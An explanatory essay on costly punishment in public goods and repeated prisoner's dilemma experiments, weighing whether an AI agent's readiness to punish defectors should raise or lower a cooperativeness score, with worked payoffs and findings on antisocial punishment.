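# Does readiness to punish defectors count as cooperativeness or as conflict-proneness?

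## What is costly punishment, and what does it mean to give it a sign?

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower another agent's payoff after seeing what that agent did. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied it for decades in small laboratory games, mostly as a response to defectors. Defectors are agents that benefit from others' cooperation without contributing, as judged by some stated norm. Researchers in one tradition regard the readiness to punish defectors as the enforcement that keeps cooperation alive, while those in another regard it as a source of feuds and wasted resources. The disagreement now matters in practice because researchers have begun to measure how cooperative AI agents are, and anyone who builds such a measure has to decide whether punishing should raise or lower an agent's score.

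*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) begins with a case that could fit either tradition. During the 1979 oil crisis, American drivers queued for petrol. Some tried to push in, others fought them, and somebody shot one queue-jumper dead. An orderly queue benefits everyone in it, yet each driver would gain by jumping ahead. The drivers who confronted the queue-jumpers were protecting something of common value at their own risk, but they were also brawling.

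### One round of the public goods game

In a social dilemma, each member of a group does best by not cooperating, although the group does best if everyone cooperates. The usual laboratory version is the public goods game. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four players each receive 20 tokens and simultaneously decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens and raises the group's total by 0.6, since the four payments total 1.6.

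Fehr and Gächter write the payoff of player *i* in general form as

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + … + gₙ), with 0 < a < 1 < na,

where y is the endowment, gᵢ the player's contribution, n the size of the group and a the return to each player per token. Because a is below 1, a selfish player keeps everything whatever the others do. Because na is above 1, the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. With the numbers above, four full contributors earn 32 tokens each and four defectors earn 20 each.

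In the punishment stage that follows, each player sees what the others contributed and may assign up to ten deduction points to any other player. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. Nobody receives the tokens that the target loses.

Suppose that three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. Each contributor ends the first stage with 24, and the defector has 44 because he also kept his 20. Welfare, meaning the sum of all payoffs after deducting the costs of punishing and of being punished, is 116. Now each contributor spends 2 tokens to punish the defector. Each contributor falls to 22, and the defector loses 18 and falls to 26, which is less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Welfare drops by 24, to 92.

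If the three contributors spend equally, each must spend at least two tokens to make defecting earn less than contributing, since one token each would leave the defector with 35. At two tokens each, all three must take part. If one holds back, the other two bring the defector down to exactly 32, the same as contributing would have earned, and the one who held back keeps 24 tokens instead of 22. That player is a second-order free-rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves others to pay for punishment.

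Whether the punishment was worth the 24 lost tokens depends on what happens next and on what would have happened without it. If the defector starts to contribute, welfare is 128 in every later round. If one member would otherwise have kept defecting (116 a round), the group gains 12 a round and recovers its loss in two rounds. If contributions would otherwise have collapsed across the group (80 a round), it gains 48 a round and recovers its loss in one. If the defector's behaviour does not change, the group never recovers the loss. Herrmann and colleagues had each group play ten rounds, and the totals over ten rounds are as follows.

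| Course of play | Round one | Each later round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute throughout | 128 | 128 | 1,280 |
| Contributors punish once, defector then contributes | 92 | 128 | 1,244 |
| One lasting defector, no punishment | 116 | 116 | 1,160 |
| Contributors punish every round, defector never changes | 92 | 92 | 920 |
| All contributions stop after round one | 116 | 80 | 836 |

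The last row is a worst case. Without a punishment stage, contributions fell over time almost everywhere Herrmann and colleagues ran the game, but the ten-round averages were still between 4.9 and 11.5 tokens out of 20.

The fall in welfare also depends on how much punishing costs. In Fehr and Gächter's 1999 experiment, each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Under those rules, three contributors could cut the defector's earnings from 44 to 30.8 by spending one token each, and welfare would fall by 16.2 instead of 24.

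An individual contributor's costs and gains from punishing differ from the group's. She pays 2 tokens and, if the defector reforms, earns 8 more in every later round. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) therefore argues that punishment in repeated games with the same players is often self-interested. This does not explain why some people punish those they will never meet again. To explain that, theorists have proposed strong reciprocity, a disposition to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when doing so brings no later gain.

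### Withdrawing help, and who does the punishing

An agent can respond to a defector by withdrawing cooperation, which means it stops helping. People often call this punishment too. *Punishment*, a review of the evidence from biology and economics by Raihani and Bshary (2019), separates it from harming the defector at a loss to oneself. Withholding help is easy to explain because it spares the agent the effort or resources that helping takes, while accepting a loss to do harm is harder to explain. The review starts from an older definition by the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker, in which punishment has three parts: one individual cheats, the victim accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the victim. The third part is a problem for an evaluator because it excludes punishment that merely starts a fight. The wider definition avoids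 this by leaving the outcome open.

A game by Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish* (2008), lets one compare the two responses directly. Two players meet repeatedly and choose among three moves. Cooperating means paying 1 unit so that the other gains 2 (or 3, in a second version). Defecting means gaining 1 at a cost of 1 to the other. Punishing means paying 1 so that the other loses 4. Added up over both players, in the first version, a cooperative move creates 1 unit, a defection creates nothing, and a punishment destroys 5. A player who answers defection with defection follows the rule of tit-for-tat; a player who answers with punishment escalates. (Defection in this game still takes a unit from the partner, so it is somewhat harsher than merely ceasing to help.)

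In a group, it is much less clear than between two players that withdrawal is a cheaper and gentler sanction than punishment. If one of the three contributors in the round above withdraws, the defector drops from 44 tokens to 36, the two remaining contributors each drop from 24 to 16, and the one who withdrew rises from 24 to 36. The withdrawal takes as much from each bystander as from the defector, and it rewards the agent who withdrew. If all three withdraw, total welfare falls to 80, below the 92 that remained after punishment, and stays there until somebody contributes again. Contributors can single out the defector in the punishment stage but not in the contribution stage.

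A third response is to leave. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, describe three options for someone with an uncooperative partner: go on strike, inflict a cost, or find another partner. Where better partners are easy to find, even a strike is wasteful, because the time spent reforming a defector could be spent with a cooperator. They also cite a repeated two-player experiment in which inflicting a cost drew no more cooperation from partners than withdrawing for one round did. Raihani and Bshary report that people outside the laboratory often withhold help, keep their distance or expel the offender. The high rates of punishment in experiments may partly reflect the lack of such options. Likewise, more AI agents will punish in a test that offers only punishment or inaction than in one that also lets them leave.

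It also matters who punishes. In the public goods game, the punishers are peers whom the defector has harmed, since each of them loses 8 tokens when the defector withholds 20. A third party punishes without having lost anything. Institutions such as courts can also punish. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, argues that institutions typically solve real social dilemmas by coordinating punishment and reducing its cost, and that there is no evidence of costly punishment enforcing cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists study. If he is right, peer punishment in the laboratory is a poor guide to how societies keep order. Peer punishment still matters most for scoring individual agents, because an evaluator can learn little about one agent's disposition from a fine that a court imposes.

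### Propensities, scores and signs

A propensity is what an AI system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Nearly any agent that understands the rules above can assign deduction points; its propensity to punish is whether it tends to do so, against whom and how heavily. A cooperativeness score is a number that an evaluator computes from an agent's behaviour in games or written scenarios to summarise its propensity to cooperate.

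The sign of punishment is whether punishing a defector raises, lowers or doesn't change that score when the rest of the agent's conduct stays the same. Suppose two agents each contribute 20 tokens, but only one punishes the defector. The punisher ranks above the other agent, the second-order free-rider, if the sign is positive, below it if the sign is negative, and level with it if the sign is zero.

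Evaluators may give punishment a sign without noticing. If a score counts only an agent's own contributions, the sign is zero. If it uses welfare, the sign is negative when the game stops after one round, but can be positive over ten rounds if the defector starts cooperating. Punishment can also raise contributions while lowering welfare. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) compared games with and without punishment across hundreds of settings. In their first wave of experiments, the punishment option raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. Efficiency measures group earnings on a scale where full defection is 0 and full cooperation is 1. An evaluator would therefore have rated the punishment option favorably if they looked at contributions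 and unfavorably if they looked at earnings.

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on conflict and cooperation among AI systems, and its *Research Grants 2025* call gave especially high priority to work on evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* uses punitiveness as its example of a propensity that can enhance cooperation in one context and promote conflict in another. It also separates cooperativeness from pure altruism. An unconditional cooperator is open to exploitation, and the foundation doubts that anyone would deploy one in most real settings. It wants propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present. That is a reason to want some response to defectors, but it does not settle which response, since an agent can also resist exploitation by withdrawing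 its help.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group concerned with extreme suffering that conflict between advanced AI systems might cause. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the center, lists punitiveness among the properties that could make an AI system more likely to start or escalate catastrophic conflict. She adds that researchers must distinguish it from desirable behaviour such as norm enforcement and deterrence. She first describes punitiveness as a tendency towards "large" punishments, and later as a tendency towards "disproportionately large" ones. The difference matters in the worked round, where 2 tokens from each contributor already made defection a losing choice. Had each spent 4, the defector would have fallen to 8 tokens and welfare to 68, and the group would have needed four rounds instead of two to make up the loss against one lasting defector.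 If deterrence is the standard, the extra 2 tokens are excess. An evaluator who penalised every punishment would miss the distinction Taylor asks for.

Punishment can also differ in motive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* distinguishes vengefulness, an intrinsic wish to harm those who have done wrong, from punishing norm violations as a means to some other end. It accepts that agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and it calls for tests that can tell the two apart. Counting deduction points is not such a test, because a vengeful agent and one that punishes to deter may both spend the same 2 tokens. Harsh dispositions can also fail to show in behaviour. In the center's example, agents cooperate in training because each would answer a single defection with endless retaliation. The threat prevents defection, so no agent carries it out,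 and training has no chance to correct its severity.

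## Why might punishing defectors count as cooperation?

One argument for counting punishment as cooperation is that punishing is itself a kind of contribution. A contributor gives up tokens and the rest of the group gains. The same is true of a punisher if the defector reforms, so anyone who calls contributing cooperative needs a reason not to call punishing cooperative too.

### What makes punishment altruistic

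The theorists of strong reciprocity go further and call such punishment altruistic. They have meant more than one thing by the word.

In *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, Bowles and Gintis (2003) suggest that many people are disposed to punish those who violate norms that benefit the group, "even when this reduces their fitness relative to other group members". Fitness here is an agent's success in passing on its behaviour to offspring or imitators. Because the comparison is with other group members, a punisher can profit and still be altruistic. In the worked round, the gains from a reformed defector soon repay the punisher's 2 tokens, but a fellow contributor who left the punishing to others would gain just as much without paying them.

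In many of the experiments the punisher gains nothing. In Elster's (2005) description, A bears the cost of punishing B for defecting and never meets B again. B then behaves more cooperatively in a later game with someone else, who receives the benefit.

Neither usage requires the punisher to be kind. In the final version of their study, published in 2000, Fehr and Gächter write that punishing defectors is clearly inconsistent with pure altruism, and also with "warm-glow" altruism, in which people enjoy the act of giving. An altruist of either sort would never pay to reduce someone else's payoff. In their longer working paper, they attribute the punishment to anger. Free-riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators, which grew stronger the further the free-rider fell below the group's standard. "Altruistic punishment" therefore describes who pays and who benefits, so an evaluator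 who wants to reward good motives cannot infer them from the term.

### Experiments with partners and strangers

Fehr and Gächter tested 112 students in Zurich from many fields other than economics. Everyone played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Forty students stayed in the same group of four. The other 72 changed groups at random after every round, so a punisher could expect almost no later benefit from changing anyone's behavior. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other members' contributions in a new random order each round, which kept players from tracking one another or building a reputation. If all the players cared only about money, and all knew this about each other, nobody would punish or contribute under any of these conditions.

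The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, looked very different from that prediction:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round without punishment, 75% of players in changing groups and 53% of those in fixed groups gave nothing. With punishment, 82.5% of players in fixed groups gave everything. Players in changing groups never settled on a common standard, and their most frequent last-round contribution, 15 tokens, made up only 14% of choices. Punishment therefore prevented cooperation from collapsing among strangers but did not produce full cooperation.

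When the experimenters added the punishment stage after ten rounds without one, contributions jumped in the next round. Players choose their contributions before the punishment stage, so nobody had yet punished anybody, and the prospect of punishment was enough to raise contributions. When the experimenters removed the stage, contributions dropped at once.

Punishers mostly aimed at low contributors. In the fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, each of which took away a tenth of their earnings for the round. Each further token of shortfall added about 0.42 points in fixed groups and 0.24 in changing ones. Players who gave more than the average received far fewer points, and how much more they gave made no significant difference. A free-rider could therefore escape most of the punishment by contributing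 more, and many did. In the fixed groups, 125 sanctions fell on players who had contributed less than everything, and after 89% of them the target gave more in the next round, with an average rise of 4.6 tokens. In the changing groups the figure was 78% of 368, with an average rise of 3.8 tokens. Fehr and Gächter give no matching figures for low contributors who escaped punishment, so some of these rises might have happened anyway. The comparison between rounds with and without a punishment stage is better evidence that punishment raises contributions, but average earnings after the cost of punishing overtook those in the no-punishment condition only from the fourth round in fixed groups and in the last two rounds in changing ones.

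Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment removed the chance of meeting again that remains when strangers are matched at random. *Who Punishes?* (Roberts, Vakirtzis and colleagues, 2013) describes a design in which no two participants played together more than once, and a player could give up 1 unit to take 3 from another. Players still routinely punished those who contributed less than average, and those who were punished contributed more in later rounds, even though they were now playing with new people. The benefit of punishment therefore went to strangers, as in the pattern Elster describes.

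In these experiments, the researchers decided who would play under the threat of punishment. In a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Most avoided the sanctions at first, but over time the entire population moved to the sanctioning group and cooperated strongly there. This counters the suspicion that people cooperate under punishment only because the experimenter gives them no way to leave. It is weaker evidence about punishment itself, because members of the sanctioning group could also reward one another. Joining that group also doesn't show that a person is willing to punish, since some may have joined because they expected others to do it.

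### The second-order free-rider problem

If punishment keeps cooperation going, a cooperator does best by contributing and leaving the punishing to others, which is a serious difficulty for the whole theory. Roberts and colleagues asked 211 visitors to a science museum to imagine that they and nine other people had pooled money for an investment. Everyone was supposed to put in £1,000, but one member put in £200 and took an equal share of the profits. On a nine-point scale, the visitors' desire to punish the cheat averaged 5.4 among men and 4.7 among women, yet 60% said they would spend nothing of their own to do so. Although the cheat was imaginary, these answers suggest that many people want cheats punished but would like somebody else to pay, which fits the incentive.

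Contributors who never punish do better than punishers, so others copy them or they leave more offspring. Over many generations, punishers should become so rare that defectors again do better than contributors, and cooperation then collapses too. Simply adding agents who punish the non-punishers does not help, because those agents do worse than contributors who leave this punishing to others.

Bowles and Gintis tested how serious the problem of second-order free-riding is by simulating populations under conditions meant to resemble human life in the 100,000 years before farming. Strong reciprocators were highly likely to spread even when they started out rare. Selfish agents still persisted in substantial numbers, and so did second-order free-riders, who cooperated but never punished. These free-riders benefited from the punishment without driving out the punishers.

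Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, explain how punishers can survive in spite of their disadvantage. Earlier models had implied that altruistic cooperation among unrelated individuals could last only in small groups. The new model has many groups, each containing defectors, contributors who never punish, and punishers who contribute and also punish every defector in their group. Let x be the share of contributors in a group and y the share of punishers, so that the remaining 1 − x − y defect. Contributing costs c. Everyone in the group, defectors included, receives b(x + y) from the contributions. Each defector loses py to the punishers, and each punisher spends k(1 − x − y) on punishing. Apart from a baseline that all share, the payoffs are

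contributor: b(x + y) − c

defector: b(x + y) − py

punisher: b(x + y) − c − k(1 − x − y)

Everyone in a group receives the same shared benefit, so payoffs within the group differ only by what each member loses. A contributor loses c by contributing, and a defector loses py to punishment, where y is the fraction of the group who punish. Defectors therefore do worse than contributors when py is greater than c. If c = 0.2 and p = 0.8, for example, punishers must make up more than a quarter of the group before this happens. A lone punisher among defectors loses nearly the full k = 0.2 by punishing and deters nobody.

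The payoff difference between a punisher and a contributor who never punishes is k(1 − x − y), the payoff lost by punishing multiplied by the share of defectors. If 30% of the group defects, the punisher earns 0.06 less. If 1% defects, she earns 0.002 less, and if nobody defects, the two earn the same. By contrast, in a group without punishers, a contributor earns 0.2 less than a defector whether defectors are common or rare.

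Competition between groups can then sustain punishment. Agents tend to copy those who earn more, mostly within their own group. Groups occasionally come into conflict, and the one with fewer defectors is more likely to win and replace the other. These conflicts are too infrequent to outweigh a steady disadvantage of 0.2 in a large group, but they can outweigh one of 0.002. If non-punishing contributors slowly replace a group's punishers until the punishers fall below a quarter, defectors spread, and the group becomes likely to lose to a neighbour that has kept its punishers. In the simulations, punishment and cooperation could persist together in much larger groups than cooperation could alone, even though the interactions were anonymous and one-off.

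The result depends on groups that compete and stay reasonably distinct. If agents move or copy freely between groups, the groups become alike and competition has few differences to select between. The model also needs a group that already has many punishers, and it does not explain how that group arose. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) addresses this gap. It points out that people often punish free-riders together when the gains outweigh the losses, whereas earlier models had each punisher act alone. In the 2010 model, agents punish only when enough others are ready to join in, so a rare punisher does not waste resources punishing without enough support. A lone punisher would have failed in the worked round, where 2 tokens from a single contributor would have left the defector with 38, still more than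 he would have earned by contributing. An agent that waits for others to join in may be a better enforcer than one that always punishes, but an evaluator who tests it alone will see no punishment.

### Threats between agents that meet again

Agents that expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation without altruism. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Let each earn R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the cooperator earns S = 0. After every round, the game continues with probability δ.

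Suppose that one player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Her partner has two plans to compare. If he always cooperates, he expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If he defects now, he earns T once and P in every later round, since she will never cooperate again. He then expects T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

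With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperation and defection are each worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, so the threat is more than enough to deter defection. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, so the threat fails because future payoffs count for too little.

When a threat to punish defection succeeds, nobody carries it out. Two players who would each respond to a defection by ending cooperation for good will cooperate in every round, and so will two unconditional cooperators. The two pairs' records are identical, so an evaluator who counts punishing acts would score both at zero. Similarly, in the fixed groups in Zurich that reached full contributions, the prospect of punishment could sustain contributions with little actual punishing. To measure readiness to punish, an evaluator has to make a partner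 defect, or ask what the agent would do if one did.

This threat is to withdraw cooperation, not to impose costly punishment. Against a partner who now defects, defecting earns her 1 and cooperating earns her 0, so she loses nothing by carrying out the threat. That makes it credible even from a selfish player. Economists and biologists call this weak reciprocity, as distinct from strong reciprocity (Guala 2010). The success of such threats in repeated games is not a reason to reward costly punishment, because they work without it.

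### What does resisting exploitation require?

An unconditional cooperator doesn't threaten to punish defection, so its partner gains by defecting. With the payoffs above, the partner earns 5 points a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and each defection lowers the cooperator's score by 3. The damage can spread if others copy the successful defector. This is why the Cooperative AI Foundation separates cooperativeness from pure altruism.

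That doesn't mean a cooperative agent must be willing to harm defectors at its own expense. Three agents might respond differently to a partner who defects in all ten rounds of the game above. The first cooperates in every round. The second cooperates in the opening round and then withdraws. The third keeps cooperating but gives up 1 point after each defection to take 3 from the partner, the rate used in the 2002 experiment.

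| The agent's response | Agent's total | Defector's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates regardless | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Withdraws after the opening round | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Keeps cooperating and punishes | −10 | 20 | 10 |

The partner would have earned 30 points by cooperating throughout. Defecting earned it 20 points more than that against the unconditional cooperator, but less than that against either of the other agents. The combined total is still highest when the agent lets itself be exploited, so an evaluator who looked only at welfare in this one match would prefer the agent that gives its partner the most reason to defect. Withdrawal left the defector with fewer points than punishment did, and the agent also lost fewer points by withdrawing. Between two players who keep meeting, the exploitability argument supports responding to defection, but it gives no special support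 to a response that sacrifices the agent's own points.

Groups are a harder case because withdrawing cooperation also hurts the other contributors. This is central to Fehr and Gächter's explanation. Without a punishment stage, people who dislike being exploited can respond to selfish members only by defecting too, which pushes the remaining cooperators to give up. Fehr and Gächter summarise a theoretical model by Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt in which a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from sustaining cooperation when nobody can punish, but even a fair-minded minority can enforce full cooperation when players can punish. The decline in contributions in ordinary public goods games fits this account. Across twelve earlier experiments without punishment, average contributions began at 40 to 60% of the endowment, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the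 final round.

If members of a group can exclude a defector, they can single him out without punishing him. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which purely selfish players who can ostracise defectors keep cooperating in every round but the last. Fehr and Gächter's own example from outside the laboratory, the treatment of strike-breakers during the British miners' strike of 1984, also consists mostly of exclusion. Miners' communities boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. Such exclusion is closer to withdrawing cooperation than to paying to harm the offenders.

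The case for counting costly punishment as cooperation is strongest where players can neither exclude a defector nor refuse to deal with him later. This was true of the changing groups in Zurich, where contributions in the last round still averaged 12.3 tokens with punishment, against 1.9 without it. An evaluator who tests agents under similar conditions has a reason to count readiness to punish in an agent's favour. Doing the same in a repeated game between two agents, or in a group that can expel its members, would favour an agent that gives up some of its own payoff to harm a defector over one that protects itself just as well by withdrawing.

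## When does punishment cause feuds and losses?

Punishment leaves a group better off only if the extra cooperation it brings is worth more than the payoffs it destroys. In the public goods game described above, an extra token in the project adds 0.6 to the group's total, and a token spent on punishing takes away 4. Let Δg be the rise in the average contribution when players can punish, and let s be the average number of tokens that each player spends on punishing. Average earnings per player then change by

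0.6Δg − 4s.

The group therefore gains only if contributions rise by more than 6⅔ tokens for each token of punishment. Much of the disagreement over whether punishment helps is about what makes s large or Δg small.

### Why the highest earners did not punish

Dreber and colleagues tested 104 students from the Boston area in the two-player game with three moves (cooperate, defect or punish). Players were anonymous, and after each round they had a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner. When the pairings ended, everyone changed partners. The 1,230 pairings lasted between one and nine rounds. In control sessions, players could only cooperate or defect.

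| Partner's gain from a cooperative move | Could players punish? | Cooperative moves | Punishing moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | No | 21.2% | – |
| 2 units | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 units | No | 43.0% | – |
| 3 units | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The option to punish raised cooperation but did not significantly change average payoffs. Multiplying these rates by the payoffs, we find that the extra cooperation in the first version created about 0.31 units per move, while punishment destroyed 0.38. In the second version, cooperation created 0.33 and punishment destroyed 0.29. Each punishment destroyed 5 units, so a small number of them cancelled most or all of the gain.

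Players who punished more earned less. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished. They might have been lucky to meet cooperative partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did right after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. The link between punishing and low earnings was just as clear in the last quarter of the pairings, so practice did not make punishing profitable.

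Punishing did not have to leave a player worse off overall. In the first version, a player who punished ended the round 2 units worse off than one who defected, but a partner who switched from defecting to cooperating was worth 3 units a round, so one further round of cooperation would have made up the loss. Typically, though, punishment did not restore cooperation, and in some pairings it provoked counter-punishment, where the punished player punished back. Dreber and colleagues suggest that costly punishment may have evolved for another purpose, such as forcing weaker individuals to submit.

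In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) asked whether the result depended on both players being equally strong. They paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit. In some circumstances, punishment made the punished player more likely to defect and retaliate.

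*When Punishment Pays* raises two objections to the Boston experiment. Players had to choose between punishing and cooperating, whereas in most other experiments they contribute first and decide about punishment afterwards. The game also had only two players, so nobody needed punishment to single out the defector. Both objections limit how far the result extends. However, the paper goes too far when it argues that pairs readily reach full cooperation through tit-for-tat, so punishment could not, by definition, have raised payoffs in this game. Without punishment, Dreber and colleagues' players cooperated in only 21% of moves in one version and 43% in the other, so payoffs could have been much higher. The experiment is good evidence against rewarding punishment in two-agent tests, but weak evidence about groups.

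### Short games and long games

Dreber and colleagues acknowledged that punishment might raise payoffs in longer experiments. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). Yong (2008) reports in *Why punishment is worth it in the end* that 207 people played a public goods game in fixed groups of three, knowing from the start whether it would last ten rounds or fifty. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the project paid 0.5 to each member of the group. In some groups, players could also punish each other at the same rate as in the worked round.

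In the ten-round games, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per round than players who could not, but earned 4.7 less. In the fifty-round games, they contributed 9.6 tokens more and earned about 3 more.

Each extra token contributed to this project raises the group's total by 0.5, so the extra contributions were worth 1.8 tokens per player per round in the short games and 4.8 in the long ones. Given how earnings changed, punishment must have destroyed about 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short games and about 1.8 in the long ones. The long games therefore had more cooperation and much less punishment, both of which raised earnings.

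Part of the explanation is that groups punish heavily at first and benefit later, so a short game includes most of the punishment and little of the benefit. But even in their first ten rounds, players in the long games contributed more and punished less than players in the short games. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter explains that freeloaders know there are punishers around, so the threat is enough and punishment is "very rarely needed".

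Average earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when some players tried to free-ride and others punished freely. In *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a statement from the University of Nottingham, Sefton says that people punished free-riders even in the last round, when they had nothing to gain from it, and he attributes this to emotion. The same readiness to punish can therefore look like effective enforcement for forty-nine rounds and like spite in the last.

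A later experiment, *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had similar results. In the early rounds, groups with costly punishment earned less than groups whose members could only express disapproval. Earnings then rose steadily in the groups with costly punishment, showed no trend in those with private disapproval, and fell in those with public disapproval.

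Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) question whether the long-run result holds outside the laboratory. Players in these experiments receive a fresh endowment every round, however badly the last one went. But if hunters injure a lazy companion, the group is weaker in the next day's hunt, catches less, eats less and is weaker again the day after. Since groups do most of their punishing early, the damage has the most time to grow, and it could cancel the benefits of a long horizon. Not punishing is also risky, because cooperation may then break down. An evaluation that gives agents new resources every round leaves out one of the main ways punishment does lasting harm.

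### The price of punishing

The losses also depend on how much a punisher pays for the harm she does. In the worked round, the others had to take 12 tokens from the defector to remove his advantage. Suppose that each token a punisher spends takes r tokens from the target. The punishers then pay 12/r between them, and (if they can spend fractions of a token) the smallest loss of welfare that makes defecting no better than contributing is

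12 + 12/r.

| Target's loss per token spent (r) | Cost to each of three punishers | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 |

Deterrence takes fewer tokens when the ratio of the defector's loss to the punishers' loss is higher, and the punishers benefit most. At a ratio of 1, each punisher gives up 4 tokens, so a second-order free-rider saves 4 by letting the others punish. At a ratio of 4, he saves only 1. The total welfare loss is at least 12 tokens at any ratio, because the defector must lose that much to be deterred.

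Dreber and colleagues chose a ratio of 4 because an earlier comparison of different ratios had found it the most effective at promoting cooperation. That comparison was also the only earlier experiment they knew of in which punishment had raised average payoffs. They list a 2005 working paper by Egas and Riedl among the experiments in which punishment lowered average payoffs. The working paper was titled *The economics of altruistic punishment and the demise of cooperation*, but Egas and Riedl changed the ending to "the maintenance of cooperation" when they published it in 2008. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) still lists the published version among the experiments in which groups often earned less when they could punish. Even when a favourable ratio helps to maintain cooperation, groups do not necessarily earn more.

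A high ratio also makes it more destructive to punish contributors. Each token spent this way reduces the group's total earnings by 2 tokens at a ratio of 1 and by 5 at a ratio of 4, and deters no defection. A high ratio is therefore an advantage only in groups that direct their punishment at defectors.

### Punishing people who contribute

In many groups, people also punish those who contribute. Herrmann and colleagues ran the four-player game in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and background. Every group played both with and without punishment. Contributions were visible, so nobody could mistake a contributor for a defector. But in every participant pool, some people paid to punish those who had contributed as much as they had or more, which is called antisocial punishment. In some cities, people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

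Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, differed greatly between the four cities with the least antisocial punishment and the four with the most.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| *Least antisocial punishment* | | |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| *Most antisocial punishment* | | |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
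| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Adding a punishment stage raised contributions at least weakly significantly in eleven of the 16 cities and did not change them significantly in the other five. In Riyadh, Athens and Muscat it brought no extra contributions, so everything players spent on punishing was a loss to the group. Average contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Most earlier research was done in the United States and Western Europe, where punishment works well.

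A correlation between cities could mean that antisocial punishment destroys cooperation, or that both reflect something players brought to the game. There is evidence for each. Contributions were already lower in the first round, before anybody had punished, in cities where players later spent more on antisocial punishment. But Herrmann and colleagues also compared 273 groups while holding first-round contributions constant. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment went with about 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per round afterwards, or about 1.3 fewer when they also allowed for differences between cities. Each additional point of punishment for low contributors went with about half a token more. By these estimates, one point of antisocial punishment cancels the benefit of between two and five points of punishment for low contributors.

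Antisocial punishment may do this damage by removing defectors' reason to reform. A defector who sees contributors punished too has little to gain by contributing. Consistent with this, low contributors in the cities with more antisocial punishment raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received.

Revenge seems to be the most common motive for antisocial punishment. Players never learned who had punished them, but a defector could guess that it was one of the high contributors. The more punishment players received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they handed out in the next, a pattern that was clearly significant in seven cities. Herrmann and colleagues also consider a taste for dominance, resentment of people who look too generous, and hostility to outsiders. Some antisocial punishment may be well meant. A player who gives 5 tokens may punish another who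 also gives 5 to make her give more, but the definition still counts this as antisocial. An evaluator using this category should separate punishment of players who gave the same amount as the punisher from punishment of players who gave more.

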